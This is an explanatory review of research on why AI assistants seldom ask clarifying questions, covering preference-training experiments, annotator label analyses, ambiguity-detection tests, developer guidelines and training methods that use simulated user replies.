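These experiments show that GPT-4 asked fewer clarifying questions than would have been useful in this task, and that it was able to ask more. They don't show why it asked so few, because none of them changed how it was trained. The habit could have come from preference training or from the example responses GPT-4 imitated during SFT. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after preference training.

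### The same model before and after preference training

*Grounding Gaps* contains the main experiments of this kind. The researchers first tested OpenAI's models on the emotional support conversations. GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older style of model, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its messages, slightly more than people did. The standard GPT-3.5 asked them in 10.8% and GPT-4 in 12.3%. The researchers suspected that newer training methods had widened the gap between models and people. But the older model almost never asked clarifying questions either, at 0.12%. OpenAI's models are also closed, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

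Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. They first ran SFT for three passes through a filtered version of UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten copies of the model, called checkpoints, at even intervals during training. Starting from the checkpoint that agreed best with people, they then ran DPO for three passes through UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, and saved ten more. They tested each checkpoint on the emotional support conversations in the same way as GPT-3.5.

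The amount of SFT had no measurable relationship with how well the model agreed with people about when to use grounding acts. Agreement fell for all three acts as DPO training continued. The correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 is a perfect straight-line decline. The paper concludes that SFT doesn't improve grounding and that preference training weakens it.

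The researchers also tested models from Archangel, a set that another group had built to compare training methods. These were versions of Llama 7B trained on real human feedback from OpenAssistant, Reddit and HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. Some were trained with DPO and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. The table gives the results for clarifying questions. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, and the figure for people comes from a small separate study in which two counselors continued the same conversations.

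| Who wrote the messages | Share that asked for clarification | Agreement with people on when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 |
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after SFT | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |
| People | 3.05% | 0.48 |

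Mistral's rate of clarifying questions doubled after DPO, a form of preference training, whereas it should have fallen if such training teaches models to guess. The confidence intervals (0.47 ± 0.5 and 0.93 ± 0.8) overlap so much, though, that the rate may not have changed at all. With at most about 1,100 messages, these rates correspond to about five questions before DPO and ten after. Even before preference training, Mistral asked far fewer clarifying questions than people do.

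The pretrained Llama model, by contrast, asked about as often as people. Its rate fell by about a quarter during SFT, before any preference training. DPO then lowered it slightly further, and PPO raised it. Each of these changes also amounts to only a few messages, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, so this evidence is too weak to blame SFT instead.

The paper reports that grounding acts became 7.0% less common on average after PPO. That average obscures a 15% rise in clarifying questions, which it appears to combine with a 20% fall in follow-up questions and a 16% fall in acknowledgements.

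Agreement did fall, by more than half for Llama. This matters if it holds up, because a model that asks as often as before but at worse moments is a worse conversational partner. But it is a different problem from asking too little, and the evidence for it is also weak for clarifying questions. Each kappa for Mistral depends on whether a handful of questions happened to come where one person had asked. The ten DPO checkpoints aren't independent results, because they came from a single training run and each builds on the previous one. Even the figure for the two counselors rests on only four clarifying questions.

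The choice of starting point may have added to the apparent decline. DPO started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement, and the best of ten noisy scores is usually partly luck. A model chosen that way would tend to score lower when measured again, even without further training. This affects the comparison between the end of SFT and the end of DPO more than it affects the trend across the DPO checkpoints.

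The Mistral experiment also doesn't test human preferences, because GPT-4, not people, judged the responses in UltraFeedback. The Llama models did learn from human preferences, and after DPO they still asked for clarification about 70% as often as the human supporters. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the same conversations, so the Archangel training didn't reproduce its reluctance.

### Do the labels penalize questions?

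The other way to test the explanation is to look at the preference labels. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for responses that contained a question and found that 13.77% of the preferred responses did, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. With so many pairs, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. They conclude that the dataset signals to models that asking questions is undesirable.

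The difference is fairly small within any one pair. If questions occurred independently in the two responses, a response with a question would win about 42% of the time against one without. Preference training could still amplify a bias of that size, because it pushes the model towards whatever tends to win. But the search counted every question, including offers of further help, rhetorical questions and questions inside stories users had requested. It also didn't account for other differences between the responses. Weaker responses might contain more questions and lose for unrelated reasons.

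*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about annotators. The researchers analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one response's list from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break these differences down into a few recurring features. GPT-5 described each feature in words after examining pairs that differed strongly on it. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

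In HH-RLHF, one of these features was giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions. It appeared in 24% of pairs and raised the predicted win rate by 7 percentage points. If two responses were otherwise evenly matched, the one with direct advice would win about 53 or 54 times out of 100. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering lowered the win rate by 14 points. According to the paper, a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, when the intended lesson was to help where possible.

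The complete results are less consistent. These are the features most relevant to asking:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in predicted win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice or content instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information or advice | +3 |
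| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when unclear about the question | 0 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without asking clarifying questions | −3 |
| LMArena | Asks clarifying questions, or gives context or caveats, before answering | −4 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31 |
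| Reddit | Asks the user no follow-up questions | −9 |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 |

PRISM contains conversations about values and contentious topics, LMArena collects votes from people comparing chatbots, and Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published their preference data. Some of the smaller effects may be noise. On LMArena, for example, only 7 of the 22 features reliably predicted which response people preferred.

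Some results for the same dataset seem to contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, giving advice instead of asking raises the win rate, but so does asking instead of giving advice. The feature descriptions are approximate, because GPT-5 wrote each one from five pairs of responses, and responses that share a feature may share other traits. For example, the Reddit feature worth 31 points describes responses that are concise, direct and relevant and that also don't ask questions. The features also explain less in HH-RLHF than in the other four datasets for which the paper makes this comparison. They predicted the preferred response with a score of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.789.

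Movva and colleagues note that they can't tell whether any feature caused annotators to choose a response. But a model trained on the labels can learn a correlation even if it doesn't reflect why annotators chose as they did. For example, if annotators reject responses with questions because those responses are also vaguer, training may still discourage questions.

A more serious difficulty is that annotators may often be right to prefer answers. Most requests don't need a clarifying question, and a good annotator should reject one that delays an answer for no reason. To show that labels teach guessing, a study would have to find annotators choosing a guess when a question would have been better. This method can't do that, because it compares the two responses without using the request. The closest evidence comes from features that mention a lack of clarity. Asking when the question was unclear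 had no effect on the win rate in HH-RLHF, and asking when something was missing raised it by 4 points in Tulu 3. Neither result suggests that annotators punish questions that have a clear purpose. The 4-point gain in HH-RLHF for avoiding "tell me more" is consistent with this, since such a generic question does little to help the user supply what is missing.

Annotators also can't express a preference for clarifying questions when none of the responses they compare asks one. The responses in Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, came from a model prompted to give four answers reflecting different values. The features found there concern topics such as budget, tradition and sustainability, and none concerns clarifying questions. A model trained on data like this could learn to guess even if no annotator ever rejected a question, because the data contains no examples of a question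 being preferred.

The Archangel models' training data included HH-RLHF and Reddit votes, the only human-labeled datasets for which both kinds of evidence exist. The results don't fit the explanation especially well. HH-RLHF favors direct advice over clarifying questions by a few points, yet Llama asked for clarification about as often after DPO as before, and more often after PPO. The emotional support conversations may be too unlike the training data for the bias to show, or the bias may be too weak to matter at that scale.

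### Testing reward models and newer assistants

More recent work has tended to repeat the explanation without testing it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that annotators reward responses that seem helpful, so models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models nearly always answered directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in no more than about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

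When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. That supports the idea that models can detect ambiguity and still answer without asking. But most did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions, which means they tended to call questions ambiguous in general. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency. It was right on about 90% of unambiguous questions but recognized only 15% to 27% of ambiguous ones, so there was little sign that it detected ambiguity and answered anyway.

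Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question is answerable. Annotators' dislike of questions alone doesn't easily explain this drop, since the same trained model asks more or less often depending on what else is in its prompt. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so a habit learned from SFT examples would fit its results equally well.

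A direct test would give annotators an underspecified request with two responses, a guess and a well-aimed question, and see which they choose. It would then show them the user's reply and the final answer and have them choose again. If they switched from the guess to the question, their first choice would have been short-sighted. No published experiment appears to have done this with human annotators. Zhang and colleagues describe the second kind of judgment, the double-turn label, but used simulated users instead of annotators. Their comparison with labels from Starling, an existing reward model, mainly tests a new training method.

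*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports similar tests for other biases. It alters one property of a response (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) and checks whether people and preference models choose the same version. For four of the five properties, the researchers recruited 300 participants per study and used 100 sets of responses. In one vagueness example, most human judges preferred a reply with specific technical details, while the preference models chose a broad, superficial one. A model of human judgment can therefore acquire a bias that the people it imitates don't share. If reward models acquire such a bias against clarifying questions, training with them could teach an assistant to guess even if its annotators were willing to reward asking.

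A plausible incentive and a modest bias in HH-RLHF suggest that training on human preference labels could make a model ask for clarification less often, but there is currently no good evidence that it does. The closest experiments used models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants most people use. Developers of commercial assistants can measure how often their models ask before and after preference training, but none of the leading developers appears to have published those figures.

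## What else could make an assistant guess?

Nobody has shown that preference training causes guessing, so other explanations should be tested too. A model may not notice that a request is unclear, or it may notice but fail to act on its uncertainty. It may gain nothing by asking because it would get the answer wrong even after the user replied. Or the developer may want the assistant to guess. More than one of these could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do if told to ask.

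### Does the model notice that a request is unclear?

Early tests suggested that models mostly couldn't tell whether a query was ambiguous. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, assembled about 12,000 queries, a little under half of them ambiguous, and had five models sort a sample of 3,600 into ambiguous and clear. GPT-3.5 did best, with an average accuracy of 54%, where chance would be 50%. The smaller models tended to call most queries ambiguous, including clear ones. Having GPT-3.5 reason before it answered added three points. Giving it worked examples helped only once there were about a dozen.

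These scores probably make the models look worse than they were, because some of the queries have a second reading that hardly anyone would intend. "Tell me about the source of Nile" counts as ambiguous because there is a board game of that name. Another category is puzzles whose examples fit two rules. GPT-3.5 scored only 38% on those, mostly because it judged contradictory ones to be clear, but few users send requests like that.

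GPT-3.5 also had trouble writing useful questions. Human judges found only about half of its clarifying questions helpful. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the failures. In those where the request lacked a detail such as a date or a place, about half of the questions were about the wrong thing.

Later models detect more ambiguity, at least when prompted to look for it. In the tests by Su and Cardie, GPT-4.1 labeled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it asked for clarification in only 0.3% of its replies to the same questions. An inability to detect ambiguity can't explain a gap that large. But GPT-4.1 also applied the label to 52% of the clear questions, and to 52% of the ambiguous questions that had been rewritten to allow only one reading. The average of its accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions was 62%, and none of the other nine models did noticeably better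 without supporting passages. The labeling prompt also specified what to look for, so the results don't show that a model detects ambiguity when it is just answering.

The few clarifying questions that models asked weren't always a response to ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked more often when the user's question was ambiguous (2.3% of replies) than when it was clear (0.2%), as it should. But Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about as often in both cases (4.9% for ambiguous questions and 5.4% for clear ones).

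In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask when they are unsure. They used a game that pairs of people had already played. A speaker sees three grids, each with nine colored squares, and describes one of them, for example by saying that its bottom-left square is bright pink. The listener has to pick the right grid, which is harder when the grids have similar colors.

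Three models that can process images took the listener's part. Each one first answered every round five times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then repeated the rounds and told the models to ask a clarifying question when uncertain. The table gives results for about 480 rounds. Accuracy and confidence come from the first run, when the models couldn't ask.

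| Model | Accuracy, all rounds | Confidence, all rounds | Rounds in which it later asked | Accuracy in those rounds | Confidence in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-5-mini behaved roughly as it should, asking in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the harder ones. In the first run, it had answered wrongly in 29% of the rounds where it later asked, compared with 9% of all rounds. The larger Qwen model asked about as often in easy rounds as in hard ones, and its confidence was barely lower where it asked. But its questions weren't entirely random, since on the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds its accuracy was 63% where it asked, compared with 71% overall.

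The smaller Qwen model asked a clarifying question in at most 0.2% of rounds, even on the full set, although it picked the wrong grid almost half the time. Its five answers usually agreed with each other whether or not they were right, so their agreement was little help in detecting mistakes.

A game with colored grids is very different from ordinary chat, but the result is still informative. The instruction to ask gave the models permission, so a habit of answering immediately is a less likely reason for what they did. The smaller Qwen model's failure to connect uncertainty with asking looks like a real limitation, as does the larger one's to some extent. GPT-5-mini shows much less sign of this failure.

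### Could the model use the reply?

Under the rule from the first section, a model that can't make use of the user's reply may as well guess.

The larger Qwen model seems to have been in that position. Ali and colleagues reviewed the 116 questions it asked and judged only 42% relevant to the task. In one round it just asked the speaker to clarify which grid they meant. One of the researchers answered every question helpfully, and described the grid again more clearly when a question was no use. The model's accuracy in these rounds fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. The drop in accuracy was four rounds and could be chance, but there is no sign that the replies helped.

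In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) evaluated the decision to ask separately from the answer that follows, using conversations about companies' financial tables. In one, the user wants to know the net sales of "cream and other", the assistant asks which year, and the user's reply tells it which figures to read from the table. Before training, Llama 3 8B asked a question on 0.3% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen2.5 7B on 5.3%. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, Llama asked on 68% and Qwen on 71%, and both still answered directly on about 99% of the clear turns. But when they asked on an ambiguous turn, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%.

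The paper concludes that the models' main weakness is interpreting the user's reply. Its results don't quite establish that, because the models were bad at financial questions in general, getting only 38% and 36% of the clear turns right. GPT-4o played the user and replied "irrelevant" if the model's question didn't match the expected one, so some of the wrong answers came from asking the wrong question.

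The experiment also didn't measure how well the models would have done by guessing. Suppose a guess at the missing detail is right half the time, and after a right guess the model does as well as it does on clear turns. Llama would then answer correctly 19% of the time and Qwen 18%. Asking would gain Llama nine percentage points and Qwen nothing. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 per question, asking has to gain more than five points, so Llama should ask and Qwen should guess.

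In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) report real figures for a similar comparison. They gave six models 1,832 factual questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. The researchers picked one reading of each question at random as the intended one and scored the models' answers against it. They then gave the models a version that spelled out that reading, to simulate the best case, in which a model asks a perfect clarifying question and gets a perfect reply.

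This can't help with clear questions, so the last column shows the overall gain divided by 0.585, which estimates the gain on ambiguous questions alone.

| Model | Accuracy on the original question | Accuracy with the reading spelled out | Estimated gain on ambiguous questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 16.4 |
| OLMo2 13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 4.6 |
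| OLMo2 7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 1.0 |
| OLMo3 7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 0.9 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo2 13B exceed the five-point threshold. The other four would do better to guess, even if they always asked the right question, because they often can't answer the clarified version either.

Baan and colleagues list four conditions under which asking is ideal: a direct answer would have been wrong; the question is relevant and the user can answer it; the model couldn't have reached the right answer without the user; and the model has the knowledge to answer once the request is clear. In their tests, the first condition often held but the last often didn't. A model that lacks the facts should say so instead of asking.

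Belief-augmented generation has a model gauge its uncertainty by answering the question ten times and then reading all ten answers. The model should answer if they mostly agree, ask a clarifying question if they reflect different readings of the question, and decline if they contradict each other about the facts. In the most successful version, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.8%. However, that score excludes the questions it declined, and declining accounted for most of the gain.

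The two kinds of disagreement were hard to tell apart. When a model gave ten answers that named different actors for the same part, it sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the difference. A clarifying question based on an invented adaptation can only confuse the user.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity partly by what the model knows. In the paper's example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A question's world ambiguity is the number of correct answers it has, in this case two. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can supply, which is one for a model that knows only the 2016 cast. On this view, a model should decline if it can supply no correct answer, answer if it can supply one, and ask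 if it can supply two or more.

The rule is doubtful when a model knows a question has another reading but doesn't know the answer under that reading. A model might know there was a 1967 film without knowing who voiced the snake. Under the rule, it should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, which could mislead someone who meant the older film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings like this. Naming the film in the answer would avoid most of the harm, and an assistant with web search could look up the older film's cast.

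Trivia is also the strongest case for this explanation, because everything depends on which facts the model has learned. When someone wants a Valentine's card or advice on what to wear, their reply to a clarifying question supplies the missing facts, and even a fairly weak model could use them.

So guessing is the right decision for some models and some questions, but that doesn't mean models guess for this reason. If they did, the models that gain the most from a reply should ask the most. But *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the study of real requests to a commercial assistant, found that larger models didn't clearly ask more often than small ones. The six models Baan and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked or declined on only 3% of questions unless the prompt offered them those options. A model that can't use replies could learn to guess if its training rewarded the final outcome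 of conversations, but ordinary single-turn labels don't measure that outcome.

### Do developers want assistants to guess?

OpenAI's published guidance favors guessing in many cases. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" in a list of default behaviors, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025 this had grown into the more detailed advice described in the first section, under which the assistant should typically "take a stab at fulfilling the request". OpenAI also warned there that trivial questions may waste the user's time, and recommended that the assistant do preliminary work while waiting for an answer.

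One of OpenAI's examples involves software that calls the model directly. A developer wants a piece of Python code converted to JavaScript, with only the code returned. The assistant should assume a common environment for running the code and note the assumption in a comment. OpenAI counts asking which environment to use as a violation. A program waiting for code may have no way to answer a question. AI companies use the same models in chat products and offer them to other companies for use in their software, which gives them a reason to prefer a model that answers by default.

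Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules" and describes considerations for the model to weigh. That preference is too general to settle whether Claude should ask or guess about a particular request, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to guess.

Some products do ask first. When OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025, the feature typically asked the user a few questions, then spent several minutes or more searching the web and writing a report. The difference from ordinary chat makes sense if the company is weighing how much time a wrong guess would waste. Reading a paragraph about the wrong Rochester takes a few seconds, but a user might wait twenty minutes for a report on the wrong subject.

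The case for guessing first in chat can be put as a simple rule. Answering a question costs the user c every time. Spotting and correcting a wrong guess costs more, say r, but only when the guess is wrong. If the user ends up with the right answer either way, guessing first is better when

(1 − p) × r < c,

where p is again the chance that the guess is right. If a correction is three times as much trouble as a question, guessing is better whenever the model is right more than two thirds of the time. If it is ten times as much trouble, as it might be for a long report, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time.

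Models' poor judgment of ambiguity gives developers another reason to have them answer by default. Suppose a quarter of requests are underspecified, which is close to the estimate by Herlihy and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 asks a question whenever it judges a request ambiguous. If its error rates on trivia carried over to chat, it would respond to about 58% of requests with a question, and two out of three of those questions would be unnecessary. A first attempt can also help users who don't yet know what they want, because they may find it easier to react to a draft than to answer questions.

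The argument depends on users noticing wrong guesses and on models recovering from them, though Laban and Hayashi found that models often recover poorly. It also depends on many users disliking delay, which is plausible. OpenAI tells the assistant to take delay into account but gives no figures for how much users mind it.

A deliberate policy also doesn't explain why assistants ask so rarely. The Model Spec calls for questions in some cases, such as the Valentine's card. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing ibuprofen. A model that followed this guidance would ask fairly often when something important was missing. But in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the models tested, including GPT-5.4, asked a question for fewer than 11% of underspecified requests. OpenAI's policy also can't explain why Qwen models,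 which are made by Alibaba, nearly always answered directly in Su and Cardie's tests.

### Would telling the model to ask be enough?

If developers have made guessing the default, an instruction to ask should override it. The Model Spec explicitly allows this for OpenAI's models by making its advice on clarifying questions a guideline, the level of authority that users can override most easily. An instruction should also work if preference training has made the model tend to answer, provided that it can still ask clarifying questions.

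If the model can't tell which requests are unclear, telling it to ask when uncertain should produce questions in the wrong places, or none at all. If it can't use the replies, the instruction should produce more questions without better answers. The two Qwen models in the color game fit these predictions. The smaller one still almost never asked when given this instruction. The larger one asked many questions, but they had little to do with its uncertainty, and the replies didn't help it. GPT-5-mini, given the same instruction, asked more in harder rounds and was right 94% of the time when it chose to answer.

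A similar split appears in a comparison Baan and colleagues ran without the ten sampled answers. They only told each model that it could clarify, decline or answer, and let it decline again after a clarification. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 67.4% on the questions it didn't decline, compared with 59.1% on all questions when it answered as usual. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 34.6% and 33.1%. Part of any gain comes from leaving out the declined questions, but the stronger model clearly gained more from the same instruction.

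More precise instructions may not add much. Tang and colleagues told models to apply the rule about how many answers they could supply, and found little consistent improvement over a general request to clarify when needed. Models did better when they were told to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and keep only the answers they gave again when asked that question. These models seem to have difficulty working out what they know, and an instruction alone doesn't fix that.

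For stronger models, the more likely explanations are therefore a trained habit and a deliberate default. Experiments with prompts can't distinguish between them, because an instruction to ask questions would override either one.

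## How can one simulated reply teach a model to ask?

An instruction can make a strong model ask more clarifying questions, but it doesn't teach the model which questions are worth asking. Training could teach this if developers could score a question by what happens after the user replies. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, can supply that reply. The assistant then answers, and the quality of its answer becomes the question's score. Two papers from 2024 describe models trained this way, one on everyday requests for advice and the other on factual questions.

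### Keeping the questions that lead to better answers

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave three language models different roles. The questioner, Mistral 7B, is the model they wanted to improve. The role-player, the larger Mixtral 8x7B, plays a user whose persona, a short biography, is hidden from the questioner. The oracle, GPT-4, is given both the persona and the request, and writes a reference answer tailored to that user.

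One persona is Zara, an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes and likes sailing. She asks how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4's reference answer includes advice to review her latest research and check her internet connection, since the station is so remote that the interview will probably be online. The questioner can learn these details about her only by asking.

Each round of training has four steps:

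1. For each pairing of a request and a persona, the questioner and the role-player hold ten conversations, with one to three questions in each.
2. The researchers keep the conversation after which the original Mistral gives the reference answer the highest probability.
3. The questioner writes its own final answer to that conversation.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Mistral on the questions and the final answer. The new model is the questioner in the next round.

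The second step needs a score rather than a right-or-wrong mark because there is no single right way to advise Zara. An answer about presenting research becomes easier to predict once she has said that she is an astrophysicist, so a question that brings out this fact scores higher than one that doesn't.

The researchers trained on 500 requests and 100 personas and tested on another 50 requests and 10 personas. GPT-4 compared final answers from the trained and original models and chose the one that better suited the persona. After two rounds of training, the trained model won 72% of these comparisons. When other models played the user, its win rate was 65% with Mistral 7B and peaked at 62% with Gemma 7B.

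The original model also asked questions, so the 72% doesn't measure the benefit of asking over answering. The prompt told the questioner never to answer the request directly and threatened a $2,000 charge if it did. STaR-GATE can therefore improve a model's questions and its use of the replies, but it can't teach the model when to ask.

### Better questions or better answers?

Andukuri and colleagues also tried several variations on the method:

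| Variation | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72% after two rounds |
| Train on the questions only | Fell over the rounds |
| Train on GPT-4's reference answers instead of the model's own | Fell at first, then returned to 50% |
| Original model writes the final answer, using the trained model's conversation | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |
| Llama 3 8B as questioner and role-player, GPT-4 as oracle | 66% after one round |
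| Llama 3 8B in all three roles | 65% after one round |

A model trained only on questions stopped answering. After Zara had described her background, it asked her how she planned to present it instead of answering. Training on the reference answers taught the model to make up details about the user, because GPT-4 had written those answers with access to the whole persona and included details that the conversation hadn't revealed. The model advised Zara to practice her interview answers with "your pet python, Nimbus", though she had never mentioned a snake.

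The fourth row is the best test of the questions themselves, because the original Mistral wrote both final answers and only the conversations differed. The trained model's questions gave it a win rate of at most 57%, so most of the improvement to 72% seems to come from making better use of the replies. That fits Su and Healey's later finding that a model can learn when to ask and still answer badly afterwards.

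The scoring is also flawed because it can reward a model for collecting personal details that do little to help the user. GPT-4's reference answer for Zara mentions sailing and the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A question about her hobbies would make that text easier to predict, but it would do little to prepare her for an interview. GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the results, so the evaluation may favor such details too.

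Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, repeated the STaR-GATE training and had GPT-4 judge every pair of answers in both orders. The trained model won 82% of the time when its answer came first and 66% when it came second. GPT-4 favors the first answer, but the average of 74% is close to the original result, which Andukuri and colleagues obtained with randomized order. Dou and Liu also tried adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the best conversations, with the best conversation in each set as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. This raised the average win rate to 83%, while DPO without the fine-tuning reached only 61%.

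STaR-GATE scores a conversation as a whole, so a useless question can survive because the one after it was good. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, score each question separately in the game of Twenty Questions. The score is

log(probability of the secret word after the reply ÷ probability before it).

A reply that raises the probability from 1% to 4% gets a score of log 4, or about 1.39. When this score was added to the reward for winning, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters found the secret word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when trained without scores for individual questions.

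### Labels that wait for the reply

Zhang and colleagues, in the 2024 paper with the football example, compare asking with answering. They use simulated users to produce double-turn labels, as follows:

1. Take a factual question that people have already annotated with correct answers, and create one simulated user for each annotated answer.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
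3. Have each simulated user reply to each clarifying question in the way that fits the answer they expect.
4. Have a second model answer the original question after each reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they expect, and score the direct answer in the same way.
6. Rank the candidates, and put the direct answer first if it ties with a question.
7. Train the model with DPO on pairs from this ranking.

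Suppose five people ask "Who is the highest paid football player?" Zhang and colleagues used this question in 2024, when Cristiano Ronaldo was the highest-paid soccer player and Joe Burrow was the highest-paid player in the National Football League (NFL). Three of the five people are asking about soccer in general, one about the NFL, and one about England's Premier League. The assistant could ask whether they mean soccer or American football (question A) or whether they have a particular time period in mind (question B). Everyone replies "currently" to question B.

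| What the user wants | Direct answer (Ronaldo) | After question A | After question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer, worldwide (three users) | Right | Right | Right |
| NFL (one user) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Premier League (one user) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Users satisfied | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Question A beats the direct answer because it satisfies one more user. Question B satisfies the same number as the direct answer, so the direct answer wins the tie-break. DPO then trains the model to prefer question A to the direct answer, and the direct answer to question B, so the model learns that asking can be better or worse than guessing. If the same five people had given single-turn labels, the three soccer fans would probably have chosen the answer they could already see, and the direct answer would have beaten question A by three votes to two.

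The first section's rule was to ask when q − p is greater than half the penalty c. Here p is 0.6, the score for the guess, and q is 0.8, the score for question A. The double-turn label ranks a question above the guess whenever q is greater than p, and it accounts for the user's trouble in replying only through the tie-break. It therefore ranks question A above the guess even when c is 0.5, although the rule would then be to guess.

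Most training examples were simpler than this one. They came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and only about 10% of its training questions have more than one distinct annotated answer. The rest effectively had one simulated user each. For these examples, a clarifying question beats the direct answer only if the direct answer is wrong and the question leads to the right one. The resulting label can't show whether the question would also suit people who meant something else.

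### Results on factual questions

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, starting from the pretrained versions because the chat versions had already been trained on NQ-Open. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which labels some of NQ-Open's searches for ambiguity. Annotators had marked 1,172 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each, and the other 788 had one accepted answer. Newer models still rarely ask for clarification on this dataset. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, GPT-5.4 did so on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions.

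GPT-4 simulated the users during the test. Each system's F1 score, out of 100, compares the answers it gave to all the users with the full set of accepted answers. After a clarifying question, an answer counts only if it is the right one for the user who received it.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Gives several direct answers | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
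| Always asks, after SFT on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after DPO with Starling's ranking | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, after DPO with a ranking by probability of the accepted answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, after DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after DPO with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

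Double-turn labels gave the highest score for all three models. Training Llama 2 to imitate example questions raised its score 4.8 points above the score for direct answers, and teaching it which questions worked added another 6.9.

The comparison might be unfair to direct answering, because a single answer can't do well on a question with several accepted answers. The second row addresses most of that objection. In that test, the model gave as many answers as the dataset accepted, a rough version of over-answering, and did almost no better. It seems to have needed the reply to find the other answers.

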